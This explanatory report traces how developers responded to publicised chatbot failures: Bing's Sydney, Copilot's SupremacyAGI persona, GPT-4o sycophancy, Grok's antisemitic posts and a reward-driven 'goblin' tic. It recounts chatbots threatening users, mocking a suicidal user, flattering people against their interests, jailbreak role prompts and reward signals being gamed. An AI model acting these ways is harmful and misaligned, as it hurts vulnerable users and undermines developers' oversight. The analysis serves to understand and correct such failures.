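# Public backlash against chatbot misbehavior and what developers fixed

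## Where a chatbot's behavior comes from and where it can be changed

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary written language. The well-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Bing chat from Microsoft's search engine, and Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI, run on large language models, which have learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Since 2023 several of them have misbehaved publicly, and their makers have usually changed something within days. In February 2023 Bing chat, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot flatter people and urge them to make impulsive decisions. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. In 2026 Grok caused a second outcry, this time over sexualized images.

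The companies responded by changing different things, from the length of a conversation to the training of the model. Whether a failure comes back depends a good deal on which part caused it and which part they changed.

### One message, from the keyboard to the reply

A chatbot's language model receives more than the user's message. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of how it built its chat search, lists four things that the software sends to the model each time: the user's message, the recent conversation, the top web search results, and a text it calls the metaprompt. The metaprompt, usually called the system prompt, consists of standing instructions that the developer writes in advance and the software places before every conversation. Microsoft's sample line is "communicate in the user's language of choice."

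The model takes all this in as one long text and produces a continuation, a word or a piece of a word at a time. It can seem to remember something from ten minutes ago because the software has sent the earlier exchange again. Anything in the input can change the answer. Microsoft found that very long sessions pulled Bing's replies away from their intended tone, and called this conversational drift. Web pages are part of the same input as the developer's instructions. When a user on X tags Grok under a post, the input also includes the posts above.

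Chatbot products have added more parts since. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT gained a router, which chooses which of several models will answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the company keeps training the router on signals such as users switching models. Anthropic publishes the core system prompt of its chatbot Claude, but in September 2026 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the software adds more blocks for memory, web search and other tools, depending on the session, and that Anthropic doesn't publish those.

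Instructions can conflict, as when a company's system prompt asks for balance but the user demands agreement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company wants its models to resolve such conflicts. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of intended behavior, sets out a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's instructions outrank those of outside developers, and developers' instructions outrank users'. Some rules are hard limits, while others are defaults that a user may override by asking. The model has to learn this ranking in training, so how well a system prompt works depends on that training. In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model withstood 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions.

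A separate program, called an output filter, may check a chatbot's reply before the user sees it. Many of these filters also screen what users send. Bing, for example, used classifiers, which are models that sort text into labelled categories, on search queries, users' messages and the model's replies. When a classifier flagged something, Bing could withhold the reply, steer the user to another topic or send them to ordinary search.

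A chatbot's language model is one component among several. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, distinguishes models such as GPT-5 from systems such as ChatGPT, which builds a chat interface, content processing and web access around several models. The public interacts only with the system. When it fails, the cause may lie in a model or in another component.

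### Three kinds of training

In pre-training, the first stage, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, now often with images and audio, and have it predict what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any sort of text, from a legal brief to a racist rant, and has no consistent manner. Later training makes some of these continuations far more likely than others, but it doesn't obviously delete the rest. Researchers who have tried to remove particular capabilities from finished models have found this hard to do robustly.

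In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model to answer questions by having it imitate good replies to example prompts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's examples as "ideal responses written by humans or existing models." If an older model wrote the examples, the new model can pick up its quirks as well as its good habits.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody has to write an ideal reply. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec, and whether users like it, and the company says the relative weight of these signals shapes the model's behavior. The model learns whatever raises the score, which may only roughly match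 what the developer wanted. For example, people often approve of agreement, so training on their approval can produce sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests.

Developers group the last two kinds of training under the name post-training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the subject, explains that imitation comes first to establish form and reinforcement follows to push judgment. At the leading labs, though, the stages repeat. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a small round of fine-tuning, then large-scale reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on the best outputs of the resulting model, then reinforcement learning again. A habit the model picks up at one stage can therefore end up in the training data for the next.

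### Where a developer can step in

A turn limit, a cap on the number of exchanges in one conversation, is about the quickest change available. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a cap of five turns per session, which took effect the same day. The cap limits how much conversation can accumulate in the input, but it doesn't change the model's weights, its instructions, or its behavior in the first five replies.

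A developer can rewrite a chatbot's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, within hours and without changing the model's weights. In April 2025, OpenAI concluded on a Sunday that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong, and it had new instructions in place late that night. Bad instructions can take effect just as quickly. Grok's July 2025 posts followed an update that accidentally restored old instructions. By xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), that update ran for 16 hours before the company took the bot offline.

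A company that already runs an output filter can probably tighten it about as quickly. Building a new filter should take longer, since someone has to collect and label examples of what it must catch. A filter changes what reaches the user but not what the model produces. OpenAI therefore ran its main safety tests of GPT-6 Astra with the surrounding safeguards off, so that the scores would reflect the model's own behavior.

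A rollback replaces a released model with its earlier version. OpenAI's rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid breaking anything else. A rollback undoes the whole update, including its improvements, and brings back the old model's faults. It also requires an older version worth restoring. Bing's chat mode had been public only since the launch that Microsoft (2023) announced on 7 February, so when Sydney made the news that month, there was hardly any earlier version to restore.

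New post-training takes at least weeks. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, each with new post-training. It later worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT answers people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* compares the version of 15 August 2025 with the one that replaced it seven weeks later, on 3 October. OpenAI estimates that unsatisfactory replies fell by 65 to 80%, which leaves about a fifth to a third of them. Post-training alters the model's weights, so it can affect any conversation, including those nobody complained about. It normally leaves the pre-trained base in place.

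Changing the release tests affects which models are released later but leaves the current product unchanged. Before April 2025 OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it began adding one after the rollback. The October 2025 update came with new tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot, and in March 2026 OpenAI published a test suite that tries to cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible. A test can only check for failures that someone has thought of, and often those have already happened.

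### Surface fixes and root-cause changes

A fix is thorough if it reaches whatever produced the failure. A surface fix stops the failure from appearing but leaves its source in place, while a root-cause change alters the source so that the failure doesn't return under a different trigger. Training acts at a deeper level than turn limits and filters, but deeper measures are not reliably more thorough.

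Readers can tell them apart by asking whether the failure would return if the developer removed the fix, and whether it would return under a different trigger, such as another topic, another setting or the next version of the model.

The first question is meant to show whether good behavior now depends on something that must keep working on every message, such as a filter or an instruction telling the model to avoid something. Deleting a harmful instruction leaves nothing in place that could later fail. Restoring the broken version would undo any fix, so that possibility doesn't count.

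xAI provided an example of each within about a week. To explain the extremist posts of July 2025 the company said, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that it had run ablations (taking out pieces of the instructions to see which ones mattered) and traced the behavior to three lines, one of which told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. It removed the lines. If xAI's account is right, this was a root-cause change, although it touched no weights. Days later the company edited the system prompt again, this time because of the new Grok 4 model. When people asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it tended to search for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI described this as the model's own reasoning at work, and the remedy, as Willison (2025) showed from the published prompt, included a new line requiring answers from "independent analysis." That is a surface fix,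 made with the same tool. Take the line out and the habit presumably returns. xAI seems to have agreed, since according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* it meant to correct the habit in the model itself.

Ablations can show that the posts stop when certain lines are deleted, but they can't rule out that other wording would bring the posts back. If a remark about matching tone can lead a model to praise Hitler, something in the model must already have made that response possible.

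OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless verbal tic to a reward signal used in training. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI found that replies in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. A reward signal meant to encourage that personality had favored replies with creature words over replies to the same task without them in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI had applied the reward only in the Nerdy setting, but during training creature words increased at nearly the same rate outside it, and many examples containing them ended up in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

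OpenAI then made three changes. In March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins became rarer in the model then in use. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, so removing the trigger had not removed the cause. For Codex, its coding assistant, OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt that banned mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, according to Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'*. This was a surface fix, and OpenAI openly treated it as one by publishing a command that removes the instruction for users who wanted the creatures back. To address the cause, OpenAI dropped the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit, so these changes could only help later models.

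New training can also be a superficial fix, because a model trained against the exact conversations that caused complaints may behave well in those and still behave badly in similar ones. OpenAI acknowledges in its article on the Model Spec that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then act differently in new situations.

Different kinds of fixes look alike from outside at first, because each one stops the failure. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, so anyone can check an edit, but The Decoder noted how little it discloses about training data and methods. Explanations of what went wrong therefore come mostly from the companies, and an outdated line in a prompt is more comfortable for them to admit than a fault in the training. The best public check on their accounts is whether the failure returns in the same or a related form after the fix, and that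 can take months to learn.

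## Limiting the conversation: Bing's Sydney, 2023

### From a support forum to the front page

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. It had turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen or care, and then "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023) retold the exchange three months later in the Fortune article *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, Willison (2023) quoted another reply from the thread: "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

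A second user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The Microsoft representative on the forum didn't seem to know what the bot was and asked whether the post concerned Bing. No visible fix followed. Mollman could not confirm that the bot's replies were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on them. They are probably real, because they closely resemble what Bing's testers saw in February, and in November hardly anyone outside Microsoft knew that style well enough to fake it.

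Microsoft launched the new Bing as a limited preview on 7 February 2023. More than a million people joined the waitlist within 48 hours, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat's restrictive turn limits* (2023). Screenshots of hostile replies soon spread on social media, and Mowshowitz (2023) catalogued many of them in the newsletter *AI #1*. In one, the chatbot repeatedly told its user that they were not a real person. In another, while discussing a prompt injection attack (text written to override a chatbot's instructions), it called the attack's author its enemy, then said the same of the user for asking. Prakash (2023) recounted that when a Washington Post reporter revealed their profession after several questions, the chatbot replied that it felt "betrayed and angry."

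One conversation, with the New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose, reached the paper's front page. The chatbot called itself Sydney and said that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved Roose and that he was not happily married. When Roose asked it to imagine a "shadow self," it listed destructive fantasies that included manufacturing a deadly virus. The exchange left Roose "deeply unsettled."

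Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab." On 19 February Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type." The next day Ben Schmidt, of the data company Nomic, drew attention to Gupta's thread. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that Parakhin later acknowledged the team had apparently missed some cases.

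Parakhin may well have described accurately what had reached the team. The complaint was on Microsoft's own website, but the person answering it didn't know the product existed. Before launch, Microsoft had also built metrics for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), harmful content and claims that the search results didn't support. To measure harmful content, staff wrote templates of risky conversations, a model posing as a user acted them out with Bing, and GPT-4 labelled the results. A declaration of love doesn't obviously fit any of these three categories. Parakhin also said most people's conversations lasted one to three turns, so the team had little reason to look closely at the thirtieth turn.

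Matsakis thought executives could be forgiven for overlooking a few forum posts, but not how readily chatbots misbehave when users provoke them. Microsoft had already seen this happen with Tay, a Twitter chatbot it released in 2016. Tay soon began posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than 24 hours. When Bing misbehaved in 2023, Microsoft kept it running and changed it publicly.

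### Microsoft's explanation and the five-turn cap

About a week after the launch, Microsoft published what it had learned. Most of the post concerned search. It mentioned slow sports scores, for example, and said that 71% of ratings on Bing's answers were a thumbs up. On the hostile chats, it reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its "designed tone." It gave two causes: very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people wouldn't run into it.

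According to Parakhin, the boundaries between the parts of the model's input were unclear in Bing's early version, so the model could lose track of who had written what. After ten lines of arguing, the most likely next line is more arguing. Parakhin told Willison that if a user kept making rude or strange statements for several turns, the model could even start predicting the user's next message instead of replying.

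This explanation fits the arguments well, but it fits less well with the chatbot telling a married columnist that it loved him, since his questions didn't have that tone. It also doesn't cover hostility that came early. One person who had tried Bing only about four times reported that it turned defensive and suspicious over a harmless question about ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters).

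On 17 February Microsoft announced the cap of five turns per conversation, along with a cap of 50 per day, in a post reprinted in Neowin's *Bing Chat now has some hard daily and session turn limits*. Parakhin conceded on Twitter that the cap was not the best way, "just the fastest." A better method would have been to detect when a user changed the subject, since the model often tried to carry on with the old one. But that needed an extra call to a model for every message, which would have left less computing power for the people still on the waitlist.

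Microsoft also blocked certain topics. Users who asked Bing about its feelings or about Sydney now got some version of "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation." Either an instruction in the system prompt or a classifier could have this effect, and Bing seems to have filtered at least some replies after the model wrote them. One user watched it write several hundred words of a short story, delete them and say that it didn't want to discuss the topic any more.

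The cap and the cut-offs were surface fixes, since neither changed how the model would have replied if the conversation had continued. They also annoyed people who had done nothing strange. When Parakhin polled followers on whether to raise the limit to six turns, 94% of the 64 who answered wanted more than six.

### How the limits came off

Microsoft raised the limits seven times in fifteen weeks.

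| From | Turns per conversation | Turns per day | What else Microsoft had changed since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | First cap |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | No announced change to the model |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Labels separating the parts of the model's input |
| Early March | 8 | 100 | New system prompt (version 96); choice of three tones, with retrained models |
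| 8 March | 10 | 120 | General improvements, without details |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 | Test of shorter, quicker replies in the middle tone |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 | No major announced change |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | New system prompt (version 98), with fewer refusals and abrupt endings |

Microsoft first raised the chat limit as a concession to testers. In *The new Bing and Edge*, a post of 21 February, it wrote that many of them wanted longer chats back and that the company would restore them in steps.

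The change of 24 February addressed the cause that Microsoft had named. Parakhin had announced it on 18 February as a tagging system that would make Bing less confused in longer conversations, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2023). The software now marked which parts of the input were instructions, search results, user messages or the chatbot's own text. Parakhin said that the next version of the prompt required this system, and that longer conversations could return only after that version was in place, according to gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023). When Microsoft raised the limit to eight turns, gHacks took this as a sign that the tags were working (*Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*).

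The three tones, called Precise, Balanced and Creative, arrived at the start of March. Microsoft presented them as a matter of preference between short answers close to the search results and longer, chattier ones. In the same release notes, Microsoft said it had improved behavior that made replies "appear defensive or adversarial." Asked what the switch changed, Parakhin wrote that the settings used different prompts and "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). So by early March Microsoft had changed the training as well as the software around the model.

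Microsoft was also undoing some of its own caution. Version 96 significantly reduced cases where Bing refused to reply for no apparent reason, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat AI v96 Live* (2023). Neowin (2023) reported that version 98, from 5 April, targeted needless refusals and then conversations that the chatbot broke off. Parakhin later announced that Microsoft had cut the worst category of such endings to less than a third. Search Engine Roundtable asked which category that was but got no answer.

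Microsoft had traced Bing's misbehavior to sessions of 15 or more questions. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Sidebar In Stable Edge Browser & Bing Chat Limits Increase* (2023) recorded a limit of 15 by 14 March, so users could again reach the length at which Bing had misbehaved. The limit rose to 20 on 25 March, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). The threats and love letters did not return that spring, at least not in numbers that caused a second outcry, which suggests that the cap was not the only thing holding Sydney back. Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reported the last increase in June. By September, Parakhin was describing the cap mainly as a way to slow down automated traffic, writing "Nobody hits 30" in a message quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2023).

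The cap seems to have given the developers time to make deeper changes. It is much harder to tell which of those changes improved the chatbot's behavior, because the tags, the new prompt and the retrained models all arrived within about a week. Some topic cut-offs also stayed in place, and people who know that a chatbot will end the conversation stop asking it about its feelings.

### Had the model skipped a stage of training?

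Microsoft's explanation leaves open why ChatGPT rarely threatened anyone, even though it also sent the whole conversation back to its model at every turn and people spent months trying to provoke it. In February 2023 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposed that Bing's model had never been through the reinforcement learning that OpenAI gave ChatGPT. He suggested that Microsoft had received an early copy of GPT-4, then unreleased, and trained it only to imitate sample dialogues and perhaps old chatbot data.

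The difference matters once a chat moves beyond what the training examples covered, perhaps because the model made one odd remark. A model trained only by imitation then has only its pre-training to rely on, so it continues the odd text in the same vein, and each strange reply makes the next one more likely. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, which gives the model practice at recovering from a bad one. Branwen thought the transcripts showed this, since ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner while Sydney got steadily worse. Branwen called the turn limit a crude hack that worked by ending the conversation before the errors could accumulate.

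Branwen had other evidence:

- Sydney often fell into repeating the same sentence pattern over and over, a habit of models straight out of pre-training that human raters usually punish.
- Microsoft launched Bing's chat less than two and a half months after ChatGPT appeared. Branwen considered this too short to build a reinforcement learning operation from scratch, but later allowed that Microsoft had seen the model the previous summer.
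- Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for the project, gave a detailed public account of the safety work. It covered fine-tuning, simulated conversations and classifiers, and never mentioned reinforcement learning.
- Parakhin's phrase about "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" came in March, in a description of what was new.

None of this is conclusive. Many practitioners use "fine-tuning" for any further training of a finished model, including reinforcement learning, so Bird's silence on the term is weak evidence. Other people who studied the transcripts suggested that Microsoft had trained the model to play a livelier character and misjudged its personality, or that instructions to resist manipulation made it suspicious. Bing was also polite and useful to most people who asked it ordinary questions, so it had clearly received a fair amount of some kind of post-training.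 The early hostility is harder to explain on Microsoft's account than on Branwen's, because a chat that has only just started contains little that could confuse the model.

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year about rushing GPT-4 into Bing without training it further. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* and TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* summarized the report. According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI said it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre replies, and Microsoft went ahead. Branwen took this as confirmation that the model had received no reinforcement learning, but the report only supports the view that it was undertrained. A December 2023 New Yorker article, based largely on Microsoft's side of the story,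 listed reinforcement learning from human feedback among the steps Microsoft had taken. Branwen noticed the contradiction and trusted the Journal and Sydney's behavior over the New Yorker.

Microsoft has confirmed a smaller part of the hypothesis, that Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4. The company had been working with that model since late summer 2022. OpenAI spent about six months refining GPT-4 with human feedback before releasing it in March 2023, so Bing's version probably missed much of that work, though it is still unknown whether it missed all of it.

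It is also unclear which model answered Gupta. In February 2023 Microsoft described Sydney as an old codename for a feature "based on earlier models" that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 itself on Bing users in India in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in those tests and later confirmed it. If GPT-4 was behind Sydney by that November, Gupta was complaining about something close to the product Microsoft launched eleven weeks later, and the forum thread was a missed chance to fix it before launch.

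### Copilot and SupremacyAGI

By February 2024 Microsoft had renamed the chatbot Copilot and was building it into Windows and Office. That month users shared a prompt that complained about Copilot's supposed new name, SupremacyAGI, and a supposed law requiring people to worship it. Copilot often answered in that role, describing itself as an all-powerful intelligence and demanding obedience. Microsoft called this an exploit.

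Other disturbing replies surfaced at the same time. Davalos and Bass (2024), in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, described a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder and asked Copilot to avoid emojis because they caused "extreme pain." Copilot used one, apologized, used more, and then wrote that it didn't care whether the user lived or died. Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked whether he should "end it all." Copilot told him that he had a lot to live for, but in the same reply suggested that maybe he didn't and closed with a devil emoji.

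Microsoft blamed "a small number of prompts" crafted to get past its safety systems, and said it had strengthened its filters to detect and block such prompts. Fraser denied doing anything sneaky. The emoji request does look like a test, given how often Copilot used emojis, but a person in real distress could have typed Fraser's question in much the same words.

SupremacyAGI is the weakest candidate for a return of Sydney, although its name made it famous. The user supplied the name, the law and the worship, and the model played along. Like Sydney, it readily adopted whatever frame the conversation offered, which is close to the mirroring that Microsoft had described a year earlier. According to the encyclopedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)*, however, Sydney's name was an internal codename that the model had absorbed in training, and users met the character without having described it first.

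The emoji and suicide replies are much closer to the original failure. In both, the chatbot started out helpful and turned cruel without being asked to, and its own previous sentence seems to have set the direction. After a text predictor has broken a promise not to hurt someone, the most likely next line may be one a villain would say. This is the runaway pattern Branwen had described. Fraser's example took a single reply, so no turn limit would have stopped it. I would count these two as recurrences if the model behind Copilot still had something in common with the one from February 2023, but Microsoft didn't disclose whether it did.

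### Sydney as something later models have read about

Branwen also argued that press coverage could bring Sydney back, most quickly through Bing's search function. When someone asked Bing about Sydney, it retrieved articles and posts about Sydney's worst moments and added them to the model's input, where they worked much like instructions to play the character. Mowshowitz records Bing calling an article about itself misleading and a hoax, and users reported that Bing had begun to retrieve their online discussions of Sydney.

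The slower route is through training data. New models are trained on text that includes articles, screenshots and forum threads about Sydney, so they can learn the character in some detail. In 2024 Branwen noted that users had reported Sydney-like personas in Copilot and in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and suggested, given the timing, that both might come from the Sydney chats.

Later models were almost certainly trained on text about Sydney. The claim that this text makes them behave like Sydney goes much further, and the evidence for it is resemblance and dates. Testing it would mean training two similar models, one with the Sydney material and one without, and comparing how often each becomes hostile to users. A model that drifts into hostility could also draw on the many menacing computers in novels and films from long before 2023. Gupta's complaint counts against the claim too, because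 the chatbot in India was already giving people sneering replies before anyone had written about Sydney.

A model repeats the 2023 failure if it slips into the Sydney character while someone is asking about train times, but not if it imitates Sydney convincingly on request. The personas reported in later models fall somewhere between these cases, since many came from people who were deliberately looking for them. Branwen and Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, both saw implications in the episode for AI risk in general. Branwen doubted that deleting the name from future training data would be enough, because a search could always bring the descriptions back, and a model able to play the part would need only a few lines of them.

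## Editing the instructions: Grok's extremist posts, 2025 and after

Microsoft brought Bing under control by first changing the software around the model and then the model itself. When Grok misbehaved on X, xAI mostly edited the system prompt. The prompt was a reasonable place to look for the cause, since several of Grok's failures had begun with a bad instruction.

### Two unapproved edits

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on the platform and had it show its reasoning. Grok revealed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, wrote that an employee had added the line because they thought it would help, and that the company removed it as soon as users pointed it out. Babuschkin also wrote, in a since-deleted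 post reproduced in Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

Removing that line did not stop another employee from changing the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts. Asked to check a baseball pitcher's salary, it wrote about attacks on white farmers and an anti-apartheid song. Musk had promoted the genocide claim himself, though there is no evidence of state-organized killings. The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it put out a statement.

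The statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* printed in full, blamed an "unauthorized modification" that got around the company's code review. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone could comment on each change. It also promised to add checks so that employees couldn't alter the prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for failures that its automated systems missed.

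xAI never named the employee or published the instruction. Grok told users that it had orders to accept the genocide narrative as real and work it into unrelated answers, but chatbots readily invent explanations of their own behavior, and *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* sensibly treats this one as unreliable. Grok's replies only half fit it anyway. The baseball reply called the claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had rejected it. Whoever wrote the edit got the topic they wanted, but not much of the conclusion.

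The same week, Grok also questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews, saying that it was "skeptical" because numbers can be manipulated for political reasons. Sources differ on whether xAI explained this reply. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that the company blamed the unauthorized edit, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. The Decoder dates the Holocaust reply to 15 May, by which time the South Africa replies had apparently stopped. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* describes the instructions that xAI published after the incident, which told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical." That instruction could have produced doubt about the Holocaust even without the unauthorized edit. This is a guess, but if it is right, the cause was in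 text that xAI had approved.

### Sixteen hours in July

In June, Musk repeatedly complained that Grok parroted the mainstream media. On 21 June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Many replies were false, including a claim that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend xAI edited the published prompt, telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

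At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed instructions to Grok on X, and the update restored old instructions that the company had stopped using. Blaze Media's *Grok issues a formal apology* highlighted the phrase "maximally based" from the old code. "Based" is slang for holding unfashionable opinions without apology.

The next day a troll account named Cindy Steinberg described children who had died in a Texas flood as future fascists. Asked about a screenshot, Grok named Steinberg and wrote of the surname, "every damn time," a phrase antisemites use when someone they dislike has a Jewish-sounding name. Asked what the phrase meant, Grok wrote that people with such surnames kept turning up in far-left activism. A user then asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem. Grok named Hitler, and when another user asked why, it described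 camps approvingly. It also began calling itself MechaHitler, after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. Engadget reported that some of Grok's Nazi references were unprompted.

xAI said it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. is 3 p.m., so the bot kept running for at least three hours after the company knew, round-the-clock monitoring team or no. Then, as Peters, in *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*, reported, Grok stopped posting text while xAI worked to remove what it had already posted. The bot's account also announced a new measure to ban hate speech before Grok posts, which sounds like an output filter. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over Grok's remarks about Polish politicians, and Turkey blocked some of its content after it insulted President Erdoğan, according to Maginative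 (2025).

The explanation changed twice that week. On 8 July Grok's account promised to retrain the model. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and that this let people manipulate it. Late on 11 July xAI reported that the old instructions were to blame.

In May, xAI promised safeguards against employees editing the prompt without permission. In July, by its account, the harmful text arrived in an ordinary code update, with no rogue employee involved. A review of prompt edits alone would probably miss such a change.

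### How three lines could do it

xAI traced the posts to three lines by ablation. A model's replies vary from one run to the next, so a test like this means running the same threads many times, with and without each line, and comparing how often the hateful replies appear. xAI published the result without any figures, so it's unclear whether each of the three lines did damage alone or only in company with the others.

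- "You are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." A language model produces text that fits the character its instructions describe. Online, people who introduce themselves this way often go on to say something bigoted. The line also weakens the usual reason for holding back a remark, which is that it would offend someone.
- "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." Under a joke about football this gives a joke about football. Under a thread full of hateful posts it gives more hate, and since Grok's own replies become part of the thread, each one can push the next a little further. xAI said this line made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought to a thread, including hate speech.
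- "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging." People arguing on X rarely decline to answer or stop to add context, and outrage holds attention. The line went on to tell Grok not to repeat information from the original post. So when a user merely hinted at something, Grok had to add material of its own.

According to xAI, the combined effect was that Grok sometimes ignored its "core values" to make a reply more engaging.

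None of these lines mentions Jews or Nazis. The unauthorized edit in May apparently set the subject of Grok's answers, though the answers partly went against it. The July instructions covered only how Grok should reply. The antisemitism came from the posts in the thread and from the model's training, in proportions that nobody outside xAI can work out.

xAI removed the lines, but it also said that it had "refactored the entire system," and there was the new check before posting. The Decoder read the rewritten prompt, which told Grok to search for sources representing all sides of a controversy and allowed it to ignore users who tried to force a partisan answer. That second rule is a direct response to Musk's complaint about compliance. The prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them with empirical evidence "rather than anecdotal claims." So xAI kept a milder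 relative of one of the lines it had blamed. With this many changes made at once, the quiet that followed doesn't show that deleting the three lines was what worked.

### Grok 4 looks itself up

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the suspension, and within a week it had two new problems to patch. Both came from the model's ability to search the web and X before answering.

The first started with the question "What is your surname?" Grok 4 doesn't have one, so it searched the web, found the viral posts about MechaHitler, and gave that as its name. Deleting the old instructions could not have prevented this, because the new model could still read about the episode online. Bing had a similar problem when its searches turned up articles about Sydney.

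Grok 4 also had a habit of searching for Musk's opinions. The Decoder describes reasoning traces (the text a model writes out before its answer) in which Grok 4 searched Musk's posts on the Middle East, immigration and abortion. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, identified xAI as its maker, and tried to align itself with the company.

Willison (2025) found the edits in the prompts xAI published on 15 July. In the line about independent analysis, xAI also told Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok." For questions about Grok itself, xAI wrote that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and told the model to avoid searching. xAI later added "even when asked," presumably because users had found that they could get Grok to search by asking.

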